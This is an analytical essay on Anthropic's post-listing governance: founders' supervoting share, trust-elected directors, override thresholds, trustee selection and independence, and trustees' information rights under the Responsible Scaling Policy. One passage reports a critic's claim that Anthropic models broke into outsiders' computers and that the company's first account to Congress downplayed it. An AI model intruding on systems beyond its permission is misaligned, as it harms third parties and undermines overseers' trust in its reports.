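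A few decisions need a larger majority of the founders. If most of them cannot agree, the F share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes go to one board candidate and 40% to another, the F share's votes also split 60–40, and the Class A result stands. So public investors might decide a contest, but only when too few of the founders agree. Each founder can also vote their own Class A shares as they like.

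Founders can lose their place in the LLC if they leave the company, die, sell too many shares or give the others "cause" to remove them, according to The Straits Times. The limit on selling seems generous, since Lichtenberg says founders can keep their say after giving away 98% of their shares. If all seven did so, they would together hold about 34 million shares, or 0.2% of the company, and still control 50.1% of the vote.

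The number of founders needed for a majority also falls as founders leave. If only three remained and the ordinary rule still applied, two of them could direct the F share.

### The seventh seat

Reports disagree about how many of the seven directors the trust elects. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, says the trust elects four and the Class F and Class A holders elect the other three. La Nación, carrying an Associated Press report on the public filing, says the trust and those holders elect three each, and the trust's choice for the seventh seat needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control.

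The filing's wording, as quoted by the Associated Press, largely resolves the conflict. The trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who together form a majority of the board. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception, and thezvi counts the disputed seat as a Class T seat but calls it "trickier". The trust can therefore fill three of its four seats on its own but needs the committee's agreement to fill the fourth. Reuters counted the seats correctly but left out this condition, unless Anthropic added it after the draft.

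Now suppose the board votes on whether to delay the dangerous model, and the three directors whom the trust freely chooses favor the delay while the three whom stockholders elect oppose it. Real directors may well not split this way, and Amodei has publicly promised to take as long as safety requires, but the assumption shows how much each side could achieve without the other.

| The board | Vote for and against delay | Who prevails |
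|---|---|---|
| Full, and the seventh director wants the delay | 4–3 | The trust's side, and the model waits |
| Full, and the seventh director opposes it | 3–4 | The founders' side |
| Seventh seat empty, and the chief executive can break ties | 3–3, then 3–4 | The founders' side |
| Seventh seat empty, and nobody can break ties | 3–3 | Whichever side wanted the board to do nothing |

The charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. It is unclear whether he still has that vote, because neither La Nación nor Libnanews mentions it in describing the new charter. La Nación describes the seventh director's vote as "potentially tie-breaking", and a board of seven needs no other tie-breaker when everyone is present. But the company might have kept the old rule for when a director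 is absent or a seat is empty.

If the chief executive no longer has his extra vote, a tied motion fails. A 3–3 tie would then stop a model release that needs the board's approval, but if managers can release the model on their own authority, a motion to stop them would fail and the release would go ahead. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger or a change to the charter, so the trust's three directors could block either one. If the chief executive still has his extra vote, they could block neither unless he had a conflict of interest.

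The trustees might instead want a new chief executive. Amodei would have a conflict of interest and could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but a 3–3 vote would leave him in the job. To remove him, the trust's three directors would have to win over the seventh director or one of the three whom the stockholders elected. Gadinis has doubts about the trust because it can replace its own three directors as often as it likes and still have only three sure votes.

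The committee's power to refuse a candidate could leave the seventh seat empty for a long time. Suppose the trustees nominate a respected safety researcher, the committee declines, and the trustees won't nominate anybody weaker. The founders have then turned a possible 4–3 defeat into a tie, which usually suits the people already running the company. The committee can also protect a seventh director who has disappointed the trustees, because the trustees cannot remove that director without the committee's consent.

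There is a good argument for sharing this seat. The founders cannot fill it without a nomination from the trust, so the deciding vote should belong to somebody both sides accept, much as two parties to a dispute might agree on an arbitrator. But a court or an institution can usually appoint an arbitrator if the parties fail to agree, whereas this seat stays empty if the trust and the committee fail to agree. The arrangement would be fairer if a neutral person filled the seat after, say, sixty days without agreement.

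In the September draft, one of the stockholders' three directors was "still-to-be-named". If that seat and the seventh were both vacant, the trust's three directors would outnumber the two Amodeis. The founders could probably end that majority quickly, since their 50.1% lets them choose who fills the stockholders' seat.

### Anthropic's exemption from Nasdaq's rules

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" and is exempt from Nasdaq's rule that independent directors must choose or recommend board candidates. The exemption applies when one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. The rationale is that a party that can already choose the board gains little from controlling the committee that proposes its members.

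Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, although she is an executive and therefore not independent, according to a Reuters report on KSL. The trust's right to a majority thus lets a founder sit on the committee that can deny the trust its fourth director. Nasdaq's reasoning does not fit this case well, because the exemption benefits a founder rather than the trust, which supposedly controls the company.

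The protection that the committee's consent gives the founders depends partly on who appoints the committee. Under Delaware's default rule, the board appoints its own committees, so a majority of the directors could replace the members. Three directors who sided with the trust would be one vote short of that majority, so the trustees would first need the support of the director whose appointment requires the committee's consent. If the charter reserves places on the committee for founders, even four directors might not be enough.

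Anthropic does not use the exemption everywhere. Only independent directors sit on its audit and compensation committees, and the company says most of its directors are independent. It has also created a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, and Hastings is the lead independent director. The trust's directors are therefore well placed to hear about a dangerous model early, which might help them persuade a colleague before a vote. Neither member of the safety committee made his career in AI safety, so both will depend a good deal on company staff to explain what the tests mean.

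### The board after the founders

The founders' extra votes can end. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the F share without payment. The process takes 540 days in total. The Straits Times reports that the three members can include the founders' "successors", so the arrangement might outlast the original seven founders. Dissolving the LLC can also end the founders' special vote.

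Once the F share is gone, the Class A holders elect all directors except those in Class T and decide general matters, while the trust keeps its share. The board then also divides into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so about a third of the seats come up for election each year.

Companies adopted these staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. Someone who bought most of Anthropic's Class A shares would need several annual meetings to win all the stockholders' seats, and would still share the board with the trust's directors. Anthropic has an unusual reason to want this delay, because it has long worried about authoritarian states obtaining dangerous AI.

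A staggered board could also make it harder for the trustees to replace a director. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director from such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Approving a release that the trustees thought unwise would hardly count as cause. If the charter did not exempt the Class T directors from this rule, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one. Anyone drafting a trust like this one should make sure that the charter includes this exemption.

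Even so, the trust will probably be strongest once the founders have gone. No bloc will then hold a permanent majority of the general vote, and the founders will presumably have lost control of the nominating committee. But thezvi expects the F share to outlast the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. If he is right, the trustees would gain their greatest power after the decisions for which Anthropic created the trust have been made.

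### Reasons for the design, and objections to it

Anthropic describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It justifies their extra votes much as it justifies the trust, arguing that the company may have to act against its investors' financial interests. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the plan was also meant to insulate the founders from outside stockholders' pressure, according to two people who knew of it.

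Anthropic also wanted to avoid OpenAI's experience in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back five days later. When worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, he said it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, agreed that stability was a key aim but thought a similar crisis was possible. A board in which the trust's side had four votes could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, and his staff and investors would have the same reasons to revolt as OpenAI's did. The seventh seat makes such a dismissal less likely, because the founders can help to keep a hostile director from holding the fourth vote.

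Investors who campaign for stockholders' rights have long opposed shares with unequal votes. They argue that investors should be able to replace managers who waste their money, and that founders with permanent control can ignore them. Anthropic itself warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect a stockholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". Unequal voting can also block a takeover bid that most investors would like to accept. Protos complains that the public must take the founders' fitness on faith.

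Staggered boards attract similar criticism. Most large American companies have moved to electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders on matters such as executive pay. Anthropic will switch to a staggered board, but only after the founders' special votes end.

Investors still buy stock in companies with unequal votes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies are better able to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the returns. Three years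 is also too short to test the main objection, that founders may stay in charge after their judgment has declined. Stockholder returns also don't measure whether people outside the company were safer.

Defenders can reply that this structure spreads power more widely than most founder-controlled companies do. Amodei cannot direct the F share without the support of three other founders, and the trust chooses directors whom the founders cannot dismiss. This is an improvement on giving one chief executive a majority of the votes. But the seven founders have worked together for years, share a view of AI and have most of their wealth in the same stock, so they may all make the same mistake.

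Investors sometimes push a company to be more cautious. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted stockholder activists for years when they tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on that subject. Mark Zuckerberg's control of the votes let him refuse the activists. With their 50.1% of the votes, Anthropic's founders could ignore investors who demanded a faster release of the dangerous model, but they could also vote down a pension fund's proposal to wait.

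## How the trust can be amended, overruled or ended

Suppose the trustees secure their fourth director, the board delays the dangerous model by six months, and the founders think the delay is a terrible mistake. The next board election may not help them, because the same trustees will fill the same seats. The founders would need an override, a procedure that lets others change, overrule or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

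### Why the designers wanted an override

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so problems in the group could persist for decades. A rival company or a foreign government might gain influence over three of the five trustees. Or the trustees might sincerely but mistakenly conclude that Anthropic should never release another model, and a court would probably not intervene.

In 2023 Anthropic gave a more modest reason, that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It also wanted the trust to be "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", and called reconciling these aims one of its hardest design problems.

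The people best placed to overrule the trustees are the people the trustees are supposed to check. Trustees who expect to be overruled have little reason to make a decision. How much this matters depends on the voting threshold. If overruling the trustees takes 85% of all outstanding votes, they are safe as long as the holders of slightly more than 15% support them or don't vote. If a bare majority is enough, the trustees can act only when about half the voters will tolerate it, and the trust adds little to an ordinary stockholder vote.

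### The 2023 design

According to Morley and colleagues, the same procedures applied to important changes to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because the trustees would then have been negotiating with directors they had chosen. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

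The lawyers called this last procedure a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. In trust law, an outsider with this kind of power over trustees is called a trust protector. The protector is often a trusted adviser of the person who created the trust, but here it is a very large group of investors.

The required supermajority was to grow as the trust filled more seats. Anthropic reasoned that as it gained experience, it would need to adjust the design less, while the stakes would be higher. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be.

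### The argument that the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch's forum post "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless" focused on those missing numbers. A few investors could easily form a supermajority if they owned most of the stock, and the post suggested that Amazon and Google might. It also argued that because a company can easily publish a percentage, Anthropic's silence meant the number was probably embarrassing. The post asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and publish an impression.

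Some replies were more pessimistic than the post. One commenter thought that few governance structures work well, especially in extreme cases, and that outsiders should assume this one was mediocre until they saw good evidence otherwise. Another pointed out that a structure can be ineffective by design or in practice. The post was about design, which better drafting can fix. It would be a worse problem if the trust failed in practice even with excellent documents. Commenters also offered constructive ideas, including prizes for better governance plans and trials of those plans at organisations where less is at stake.

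### What the charters revealed

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports the thresholds for changing the trust's rights in the company's charter, based on a copy obtained from the State of Delaware in June 2024. Stockholders had to approve any such change by one of two routes. Under the first, the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and the holders of other voting preferred stock voted as separate groups. The second counted all the voting stock together. Non-voting stock and the trust's own shares did not count.

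| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every group must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of Series A and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One pool | At least 75% of the votes | At least 85% of the votes |

Anthropic had referred to "sufficiently large supermajorities", but until November 2025 bare majorities of three groups were enough. The author called Anthropic's description odd and misleading if it referred to this rule, but acknowledged that it might refer to the unpublished trust agreement. Since the lawyers say that one set of procedures covers all the documents, the trust agreement probably used the same or similar thresholds.

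The charter also required the approval of 75% of the directors. That meant four directors on a board of five, and would mean six on a full board of seven, so any two directors could block a change. The trust had chosen two directors by May 2025. This is strong protection, although the trustees cannot order the directors they choose to vote no. The requirement would not cover a change that stockholders made through the trust agreement alone.

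The author later became less suspicious. Someone independent of Anthropic explained that the clause letting stockholders enforce the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. The author tried to work out who held which shares, only partly succeeded, and tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". Amazon and Google also turned out to have no ordinary votes, so calling the trust "powerless" was too strong. The complaint about secrecy still applied in early October 2026, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

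By then the charter had changed several times, and loops found nothing in the pre-listing version that would let other stockholders override the trust. That version did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, and presumed that the agreement lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

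The 2024 analysis had nearly reached the same conclusion. Its author noticed clauses that seemed to keep the Class T stock in existence until the trust chose to convert it, and to stop Anthropic from disempowering the trust before then. But the charter also set a threshold for changing the trust's rights, which made that reading seem "crazy", so the author set it aside.

Delaware's corporation law makes this reading more plausible. A class of stock gets its own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its special rights, and the trust holds all the Class T stock. Other stockholders therefore cannot vote those rights away unless the trust has agreed in advance to go along with them, and a trust agreement is a natural place for such a promise. The separate class vote does not automatically apply to a merger, which can replace one charter with another, so a careful drafter would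 extend it to mergers.

### Who can overrule the trust since the listing

thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If this is right, the override has changed hands. In 2023 the lawyers presented it as a protection for stockholders, and under the later thresholds it needed broad support from outside investors. Now a coalition of insiders could use it, and the pension funds and individuals who bought shares in November 2026 might have no part in it.

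The employees would vote through their Class E shares. Neither thezvi's one-line summary of the override nor Financial Express's account of Class E gives the percentage of each class that must agree. The scope of the override matters as much as the percentage. Founders might use it fairly often if it let them reverse individual decisions of the trustees, but if it could only abolish the trust, every threat to use it would cause a scandal.

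The founders' half of this coalition is recent. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven draft filings, found no founder share in the first draft. At that stage, the trust held control. A later draft added the founders' 50.1% vote, with no fixed expiry date. A new class of stock need not reduce the trust's rights, but a new power to overrule the trust surely does. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic would have needed either the trustees' consent or the old supermajority to create that power. If the trustees agreed to a weaker position, they may have had good reasons, which would be useful to hear.

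Requiring the employees' agreement is a real limit on the founders. Anthropic's staff understand the models better than most investors do, and many joined because they worry about AI. Since Class E votes depend on pledges to charity, employees who have promised to give the most away will tend to have the most votes. But they still want their donations to be large, and they work for the founders. An engineer might hesitate to vote against the chief executive, particularly if the ballot isn't secret.

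Class E ends when the founders' special share does, at about the same time as the trust gains power over the company. After that, nobody will be able to overrule the trust unless the charter gives someone else the right to do so.

### How to find the smallest coalition

The trustees' security can be judged by the smallest group of shareholders that could overrule them. Identifying that group requires the voting threshold, a list of which shares vote, and the size of each holder's stake. If all the votes are counted in a single pool, the group consists of the largest voting holders, added in order of size until their total reaches the threshold. If several classes must agree, the same count is done for each class separately and the groups are then combined.

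Leaving out non-voting stock can substantially lower the share of the company needed to overrule the trustees. Nolan (2026) put Google's stake at roughly $135 billion when Anthropic was worth $965 billion, which is 14% of the company. If all stock voted equally, an 85% override would need the owners of 85% of the company. Without Google's shares, only 86% of the company votes, and 85% of that is about 73%. Google can no longer help to overrule the trustees, but the other holders need less of the company to do it, which leaves the trustees worse off if Google would have sided with them.

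To compare the two routes in the later pre-listing rule, suppose the seven founders hold 30 of 100 votes in equal shares, Series A investors hold 10 and later investors hold 60. Under the route that needs every group, the smallest coalition is six founders, half of Series A and three-quarters of the later investors. Five founders would not be enough, because they hold only 71% of the founders' stock. This coalition has about 76 votes, fewer than the 85 that the pooled route requires.

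The route that needs fewer votes may be no easier, because each group has a veto. Two founders, with fewer than 9 votes between them, could block it. Under the pooled route, neither those two founders nor the whole of Series A, with its 10 votes, could stop everyone else. Four founders, with about 17 votes, could block both routes, so in this example the trustees would be safe if they kept four founders on their side, whatever the investors thought.

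Allowing a choice between two routes makes the trust less secure than either route would alone, because its opponents can take the easier one. A rule that counts votes in one pool is also weaker in a listed company, where anyone can buy shares. An activist fund could buy enough votes to reach the threshold, replace the trust's directors with people who cared more about profit, and sell its shares when the price rose. The fund could not buy votes in a class reserved for founders or employees. But such a class adds protection only if its members make up their own minds. If one person dominates the class, its approval adds only that person's consent.

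The table applies the method to Anthropic since the listing, using hypothetical rules. It assumes that any four founders can direct the Class F share on this question. It uses Financial Express's figures, under which each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of the total vote and make up about 3.2% of Class A.

| Hypothetical rule | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the general vote | Four founders with 56.5%, plus holders of another 10.2% |
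| 85% of the general vote | Four founders with 56.5%, plus holders of another 28.5% |
| Majorities of the founders and of Class E | Four founders, plus holders of just over half of Class E |
| Majorities of the founders, Class E and Class A | The same people, plus holders of about 37% of Class A |

The third rule comes closest to thezvi's reading. Whether it would require a mass movement of employees depends on how concentrated the pledges are. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of employees take part in the pledge-matching programme. If those 2,650 people had pledged equal amounts, it would take 1,326 of them to form a majority of Class E.

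But early employees of a successful start-up usually own far more stock than later ones. If 50 of them had each pledged a hundred times as much as each of the other 2,600, then 39 of those 50 would hold a majority of Class E, and 43 people, including four founders, could overrule the trust. These pledge sizes are invented, but the number of people needed to overrule the trust depends on how the Class E votes are distributed, so Anthropic should publish that distribution as well as the threshold.

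It also matters how quickly stockholders can act. One reader of the 2024 charter wondered how they could call a vote against the trust once its directors held a majority, and suspected that the bylaws set the procedure. If 43 people can act by signing a document, they might reverse a six-month delay within days, but if they must wait for the next annual meeting, the delay could be over before they vote.

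### What binds the directors if the Class T share goes

The trust could also lose its power without an override, if the Class T share ended or passed to someone else. Before the listing, the trust could agree to convert its stock into ordinary shares. A single ordinary share would give it one vote among more than seven billion, so conversion would end its influence even if the trust survived.

If the company cancelled or converted the share, the founders and the Class A holders would presumably elect the Class T directors, unless the charter provides otherwise. The founders have 50.1% of that joint vote, so they could then choose all seven directors.

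A transfer would be different, because the new owner might gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic has planned for this possibility. Reuters' report on KSL says that even if someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquired the Class T stock, the company's directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". The filing says such planning is meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

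These provisions are worth having, but they do much less than the trust because the safe harbour that defeated the MPower stockholders' claim leaves directors so much discretion. If the new owner chose directors who sincerely believed that fast releases benefit humanity, those directors could legally release the dangerous model at once.

The remaining protection may not be permanent either. If the founders elected the whole board, the directors could propose giving up the company's PBC status and the founders could approve it with their 50.1%, unless Anthropic's charter requires a supermajority. The seven current founders seem unlikely to do this, but a charter also has to work for their successors, who are still unknown.

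### Pressure that needs no vote

Investors and staff can sometimes defeat a decision without changing any rule, as they did after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. A supermajority clause cannot prevent this, because investors can still refuse to provide more money and employees can still resign.

Amazon and Google could press Anthropic in this way even without votes. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. If a long delay caused Anthropic to miss one, Google might be entitled to withhold the money. Both companies also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and either could be uncooperative over the next contract without mentioning the trustees.

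Anthropic can resist a financial threat better than most start-ups can. thezvi notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before the public offering raised more. Even with its large purchase commitments, it could probably survive one angry investor and a six-month delay.

Losing staff would be harder to manage. A few hundred researchers who left for a rival would take their skills at once, and the trustees could not sue anyone over it. Unlike a legal override, pressure from staff leaves the trust's formal powers intact, so outsiders may never learn that it changed a decision. For example, the trustees might withdraw a board candidate after a few worried phone calls.

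Employees could use the same power to defend the trust. If the founders tried to abolish it to release the dangerous model, the safety staff could withhold their Class E votes. If those votes were too few to stop the founders, the staff could refuse to work on the release.

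## How trustees are chosen, what they are told and what they have done

Whether a few phone calls from worried people could make the trustees drop a board candidate depends on who the trustees are, who chose them and how much they know about the model in dispute.

### How a person becomes a trustee

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a search that Anthropic said had taken a year. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves, by a vote held after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. A new trustee serves for one year, after which the others can renew the term. Morley and colleagues compare this selection process to the way a hospital's directors pick their successors.

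The consultation seems to involve direct contact between the company and candidates. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became a trustee in June 2025. In Anthropic's announcement, he said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and "the LTBT team" had made clear that the company took the challenges seriously. News reports tend to credit the company with the choice, as in the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*. This may only be journalists' shorthand, but outsiders can't tell whether the trustees find the candidates and the company comments on them, or the other way round.

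Trustees hold no Anthropic shares and receive none of the company's profits. Anthropic said they are paid only for their time and service, but did not give an amount. The amount matters because a trustee who earns $1 million a year from the post might think twice before annoying the colleagues who decide on renewal, while one who earns $30,000 can easily afford to lose it.

In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers explained whether the trustees can dismiss a colleague mid-term, how many votes a decision needs, or how many terms a trustee can serve. The Court of Chancery can remove a trustee without the other trustees' agreement. Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, has served since 2023, so he must be in at least his fourth one-year term, and any limit on terms must be at least four.

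The voting rule matters most when seats are empty. Suppose only three of the trust's five seats are filled, and two of the trustees want to replace a director who approved the dangerous model. They can do so if the rule requires a majority of serving trustees. If it requires a majority of all five seats, they need three votes, and the third trustee can block the replacement alone.

### The trustees since 2023

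The table gives each trustee's main post on joining.

| Trustee | Field and post | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health; Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development; Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management; Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
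| Paul Christiano | AI safety research; Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; Carnegie Endowment | 21 January 2026 | Between July and October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; Brookings Institution | 9 July 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |
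| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; Harvard University | 21 October 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |

Cuéllar's departure is inferred from two articles. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) listed him among the four trustees on 9 July. In October, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* (UA.News, relaying Fortune's report) said that Stubbs had filled one of two vacant seats. It named only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as his fellow trustees and gave no reason for Cuéllar's absence.

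Going by these dates, the trust has not had its full five members since December 2023. It had three for about fourteen months from April 2024, and again for almost six months from January 2026. Kingston wondered whether a supermajority of investors had voted to shrink it. That now looks unlikely, because the amended prospectus still describes a trust of five, according to Financial Express. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was planning for a fifth trustee when Bernanke joined. But because Cuéllar left, Stubbs's appointment only brought the number back to four.

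The shortage of trustees may help explain why they took so long to fill their second and third board seats. Both seats became theirs to fill when there were only three trustees, all with demanding jobs elsewhere.

### Whether the trust has moved away from AI safety

Kingston repeats an older worry that the trust's two AI safety experts, presumably Christiano and Matheny, left and nobody from their field replaced them. Christiano, who is known for his research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, left to work on AI safety for the US government. Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

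The worry is justified, because no trustee in the more than two and a half years before the listing had made a career in AI safety. Both safety experts had left by April 2024, and for the next fourteen months all three trustees came from the charity sector. The specialists in security, law, economics and physics joined later, and two of the three charity leaders left in the meantime. The usual account, that safety experts gave way to lawyers and economists, therefore isn't quite right.

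Some of the newer trustees know something about AI. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models. Stubbs has written about how AI makes research harder to reproduce, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kingston points out that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the worst outcomes seriously, but it doesn't show that he could tell a good safety test from a bad one.

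Anthropic defends the broader membership by arguing that AI will change much more than technology and business. In its announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) mentioned global health and international security, and Shah said the trust needed people who understood the balance of power between nations. Shah later praised Bernanke's independence and judgment in the 2008 financial crisis.

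The case for choosing trustees who are not AI experts is stronger than the one Anthropic makes. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, not to evaluate models. A former chair of the Federal Reserve has spent years making unpopular decisions on poor information while powerful people complained, which is closer to the hardest parts of a trustee's job than alignment research is. Someone that eminent also needs little from Anthropic. AI safety, by contrast, is a small field in which many researchers have worked for a leading AI company, might want to later, or receive money from the same few donors, so an expert who is completely independent of Anthropic may be hard to find.

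This argument supports having Bernanke, but it doesn't explain why a body of five, with a seat empty, has nobody from AI safety. To choose a safety-minded director, the trustees need to know whose reputation for safety is deserved. The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, and the four areas are the same as in 2023. Given the membership at the time of the filing, thezvi's description of the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" seems fair.

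### How trustees without shares can lose their independence

Because the trustees hold no shares, they lack the most obvious reason to favour the company's profits, but they still face other pressures. The rules that create these pressures are documented, but the effects described here are mostly inferred, and there is no public evidence that any trustee has given in to the pressures.

The trustees must consult the chief executive about new colleagues. If he calls one candidate excellent and another difficult to work with, they have a reason to prefer the first, because they depend on his cooperation. After a few such choices, the trust could consist entirely of agreeable people without anybody having planned it. Shah is the only remaining trustee whom the company's board chose, but he has presumably had a vote on every newcomer. This has kept the trust steady if his judgment is good, but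 his colleagues may well share any blind spot he has.

One-year terms add to the problem. Anthropic's lawyers say they let trustees re-evaluate one another often, and they do make it easy to drop a trustee who never reads the papers, but also one who dissents. A trustee who insists on removing the directors who released a dangerous model could lose their seat within months, and the announcement might not mention the disagreement.

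Money can also reach trustees through the organisations that employ them. Shah runs a global health charity and Fontaine runs a nonprofit think tank, and both kinds of organisation depend on donors. At the offer price, the founders' pledges to charity are worth more than $110 billion, much of which could reasonably go to global health. A trustee whose charity hopes for a grant has no financial stake in Anthropic in the usual sense, but has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the seven founders, who do. The published accounts of the trustees' independence cover equity, profits and pay, but not gifts to their employers.

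A trustee can also become too involved in the company's work. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research, and it describes the trustees as advisers to the board and management on critical decisions. Advising is useful, and it teaches trustees more than reading reports alone. But a trustee who helped to plan a release will find it harder to conclude later that the release was reckless, and harder still to replace the directors who followed the advice.

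The trustees probably depend on Anthropic most for information and staff. Under an agreement with the company, they can ask for both information and resources. Fontaine's mention of an "LTBT team" suggests that they have some staff, but doesn't show whether those people work for the trust or for Anthropic. The trustees have served part-time while holding other posts, so someone else must decide which of the company's many test results they should see.

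Whoever briefs the trustees could mislead them without lying. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. According to the list, when Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' computers, it blamed misconfigured tests and played down the possibility that the models had bad goals, and it later retreated from the letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. If Anthropic can give Congress too favourable a first account of a serious incident, a briefing for the trustees could be too favourable as well.

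### What the trustees are entitled to know

The trustees' rights to information come from Anthropic's charter, their agreement with the company, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the dangers of its models as they become more capable. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess those dangers and explain why the company is going ahead.

| What the trustees can do | Where the right comes from | Main limit |
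|---|---|---|
| Receive advance notice of certain major actions | Charter | They cannot block the action |
| Request information and resources | Agreement with the company | Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons |
| Approve or reject some Risk Reports | Scaling policy, from February 2026 | Covers only reports that rely on marginal risk |
| Receive regular briefings | Scaling policy, from April 2026 | Company staff presumably prepare them |
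| Request outside review of a Risk Report, and approve the reviewers | Scaling policy, from April 2026 | Anthropic selects the reviewers |

The right to request information is broad, covering anything "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The first exception could cause problems in the case of the dangerous model, because some of the banks and hospitals with flawed software may be customers who want the details kept secret. A company acting in good faith would remove the names and hand over the rest, but one that wanted to hide something could cite customer confidentiality as a reason to send only a two-page summary.

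The scaling policy gives the trustees their most direct say over a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on an assessment of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what the world faces anyway from other companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

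Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release the dangerous model now because a rival will be selling a similar one in two months. They would be arguing that the release adds little to the danger. Because that is a claim about marginal risk, they would need the trustees' approval. This requirement gives the trustees something close to a veto, although the charter doesn't give them one.

But the managers might instead argue that their safeguards have made the model safe enough, whatever the rival does. That isn't a claim about marginal risk, so on GovAI's account the trustees would not have to approve it. The people who write the report choose its argument, so they can choose whether it needs the trustees' approval. They could not do this too openly, since the trustees get regular briefings and would notice if they went out of their way to avoid discussing marginal risk.

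The trustees' rights to request outside review and approve the reviewers help here, because they apply to Risk Reports generally. GovAI notes that in version 3.0 Anthropic had promised an independent review if a model was highly capable and the company had heavily redacted the report. Anthropic added the trustees' rights in version 3.2, on 29 April 2026. The trustees can now request a review even when those conditions aren't met, and reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company. But they can't choose the reviewer themselves, so the company can keep proposing people until the trustees accept one.

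All the rights in the scaling policy are less secure than the charter rights because Anthropic can rewrite the policy without a stockholder vote. It revised the policy often in 2026, moving from Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. Version 3.4 still has sections on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The revisions that affected the trust strengthened it, but a later board could weaken it just as quickly. The trustees' main protection would then be their power to replace that board.

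### What the public can see

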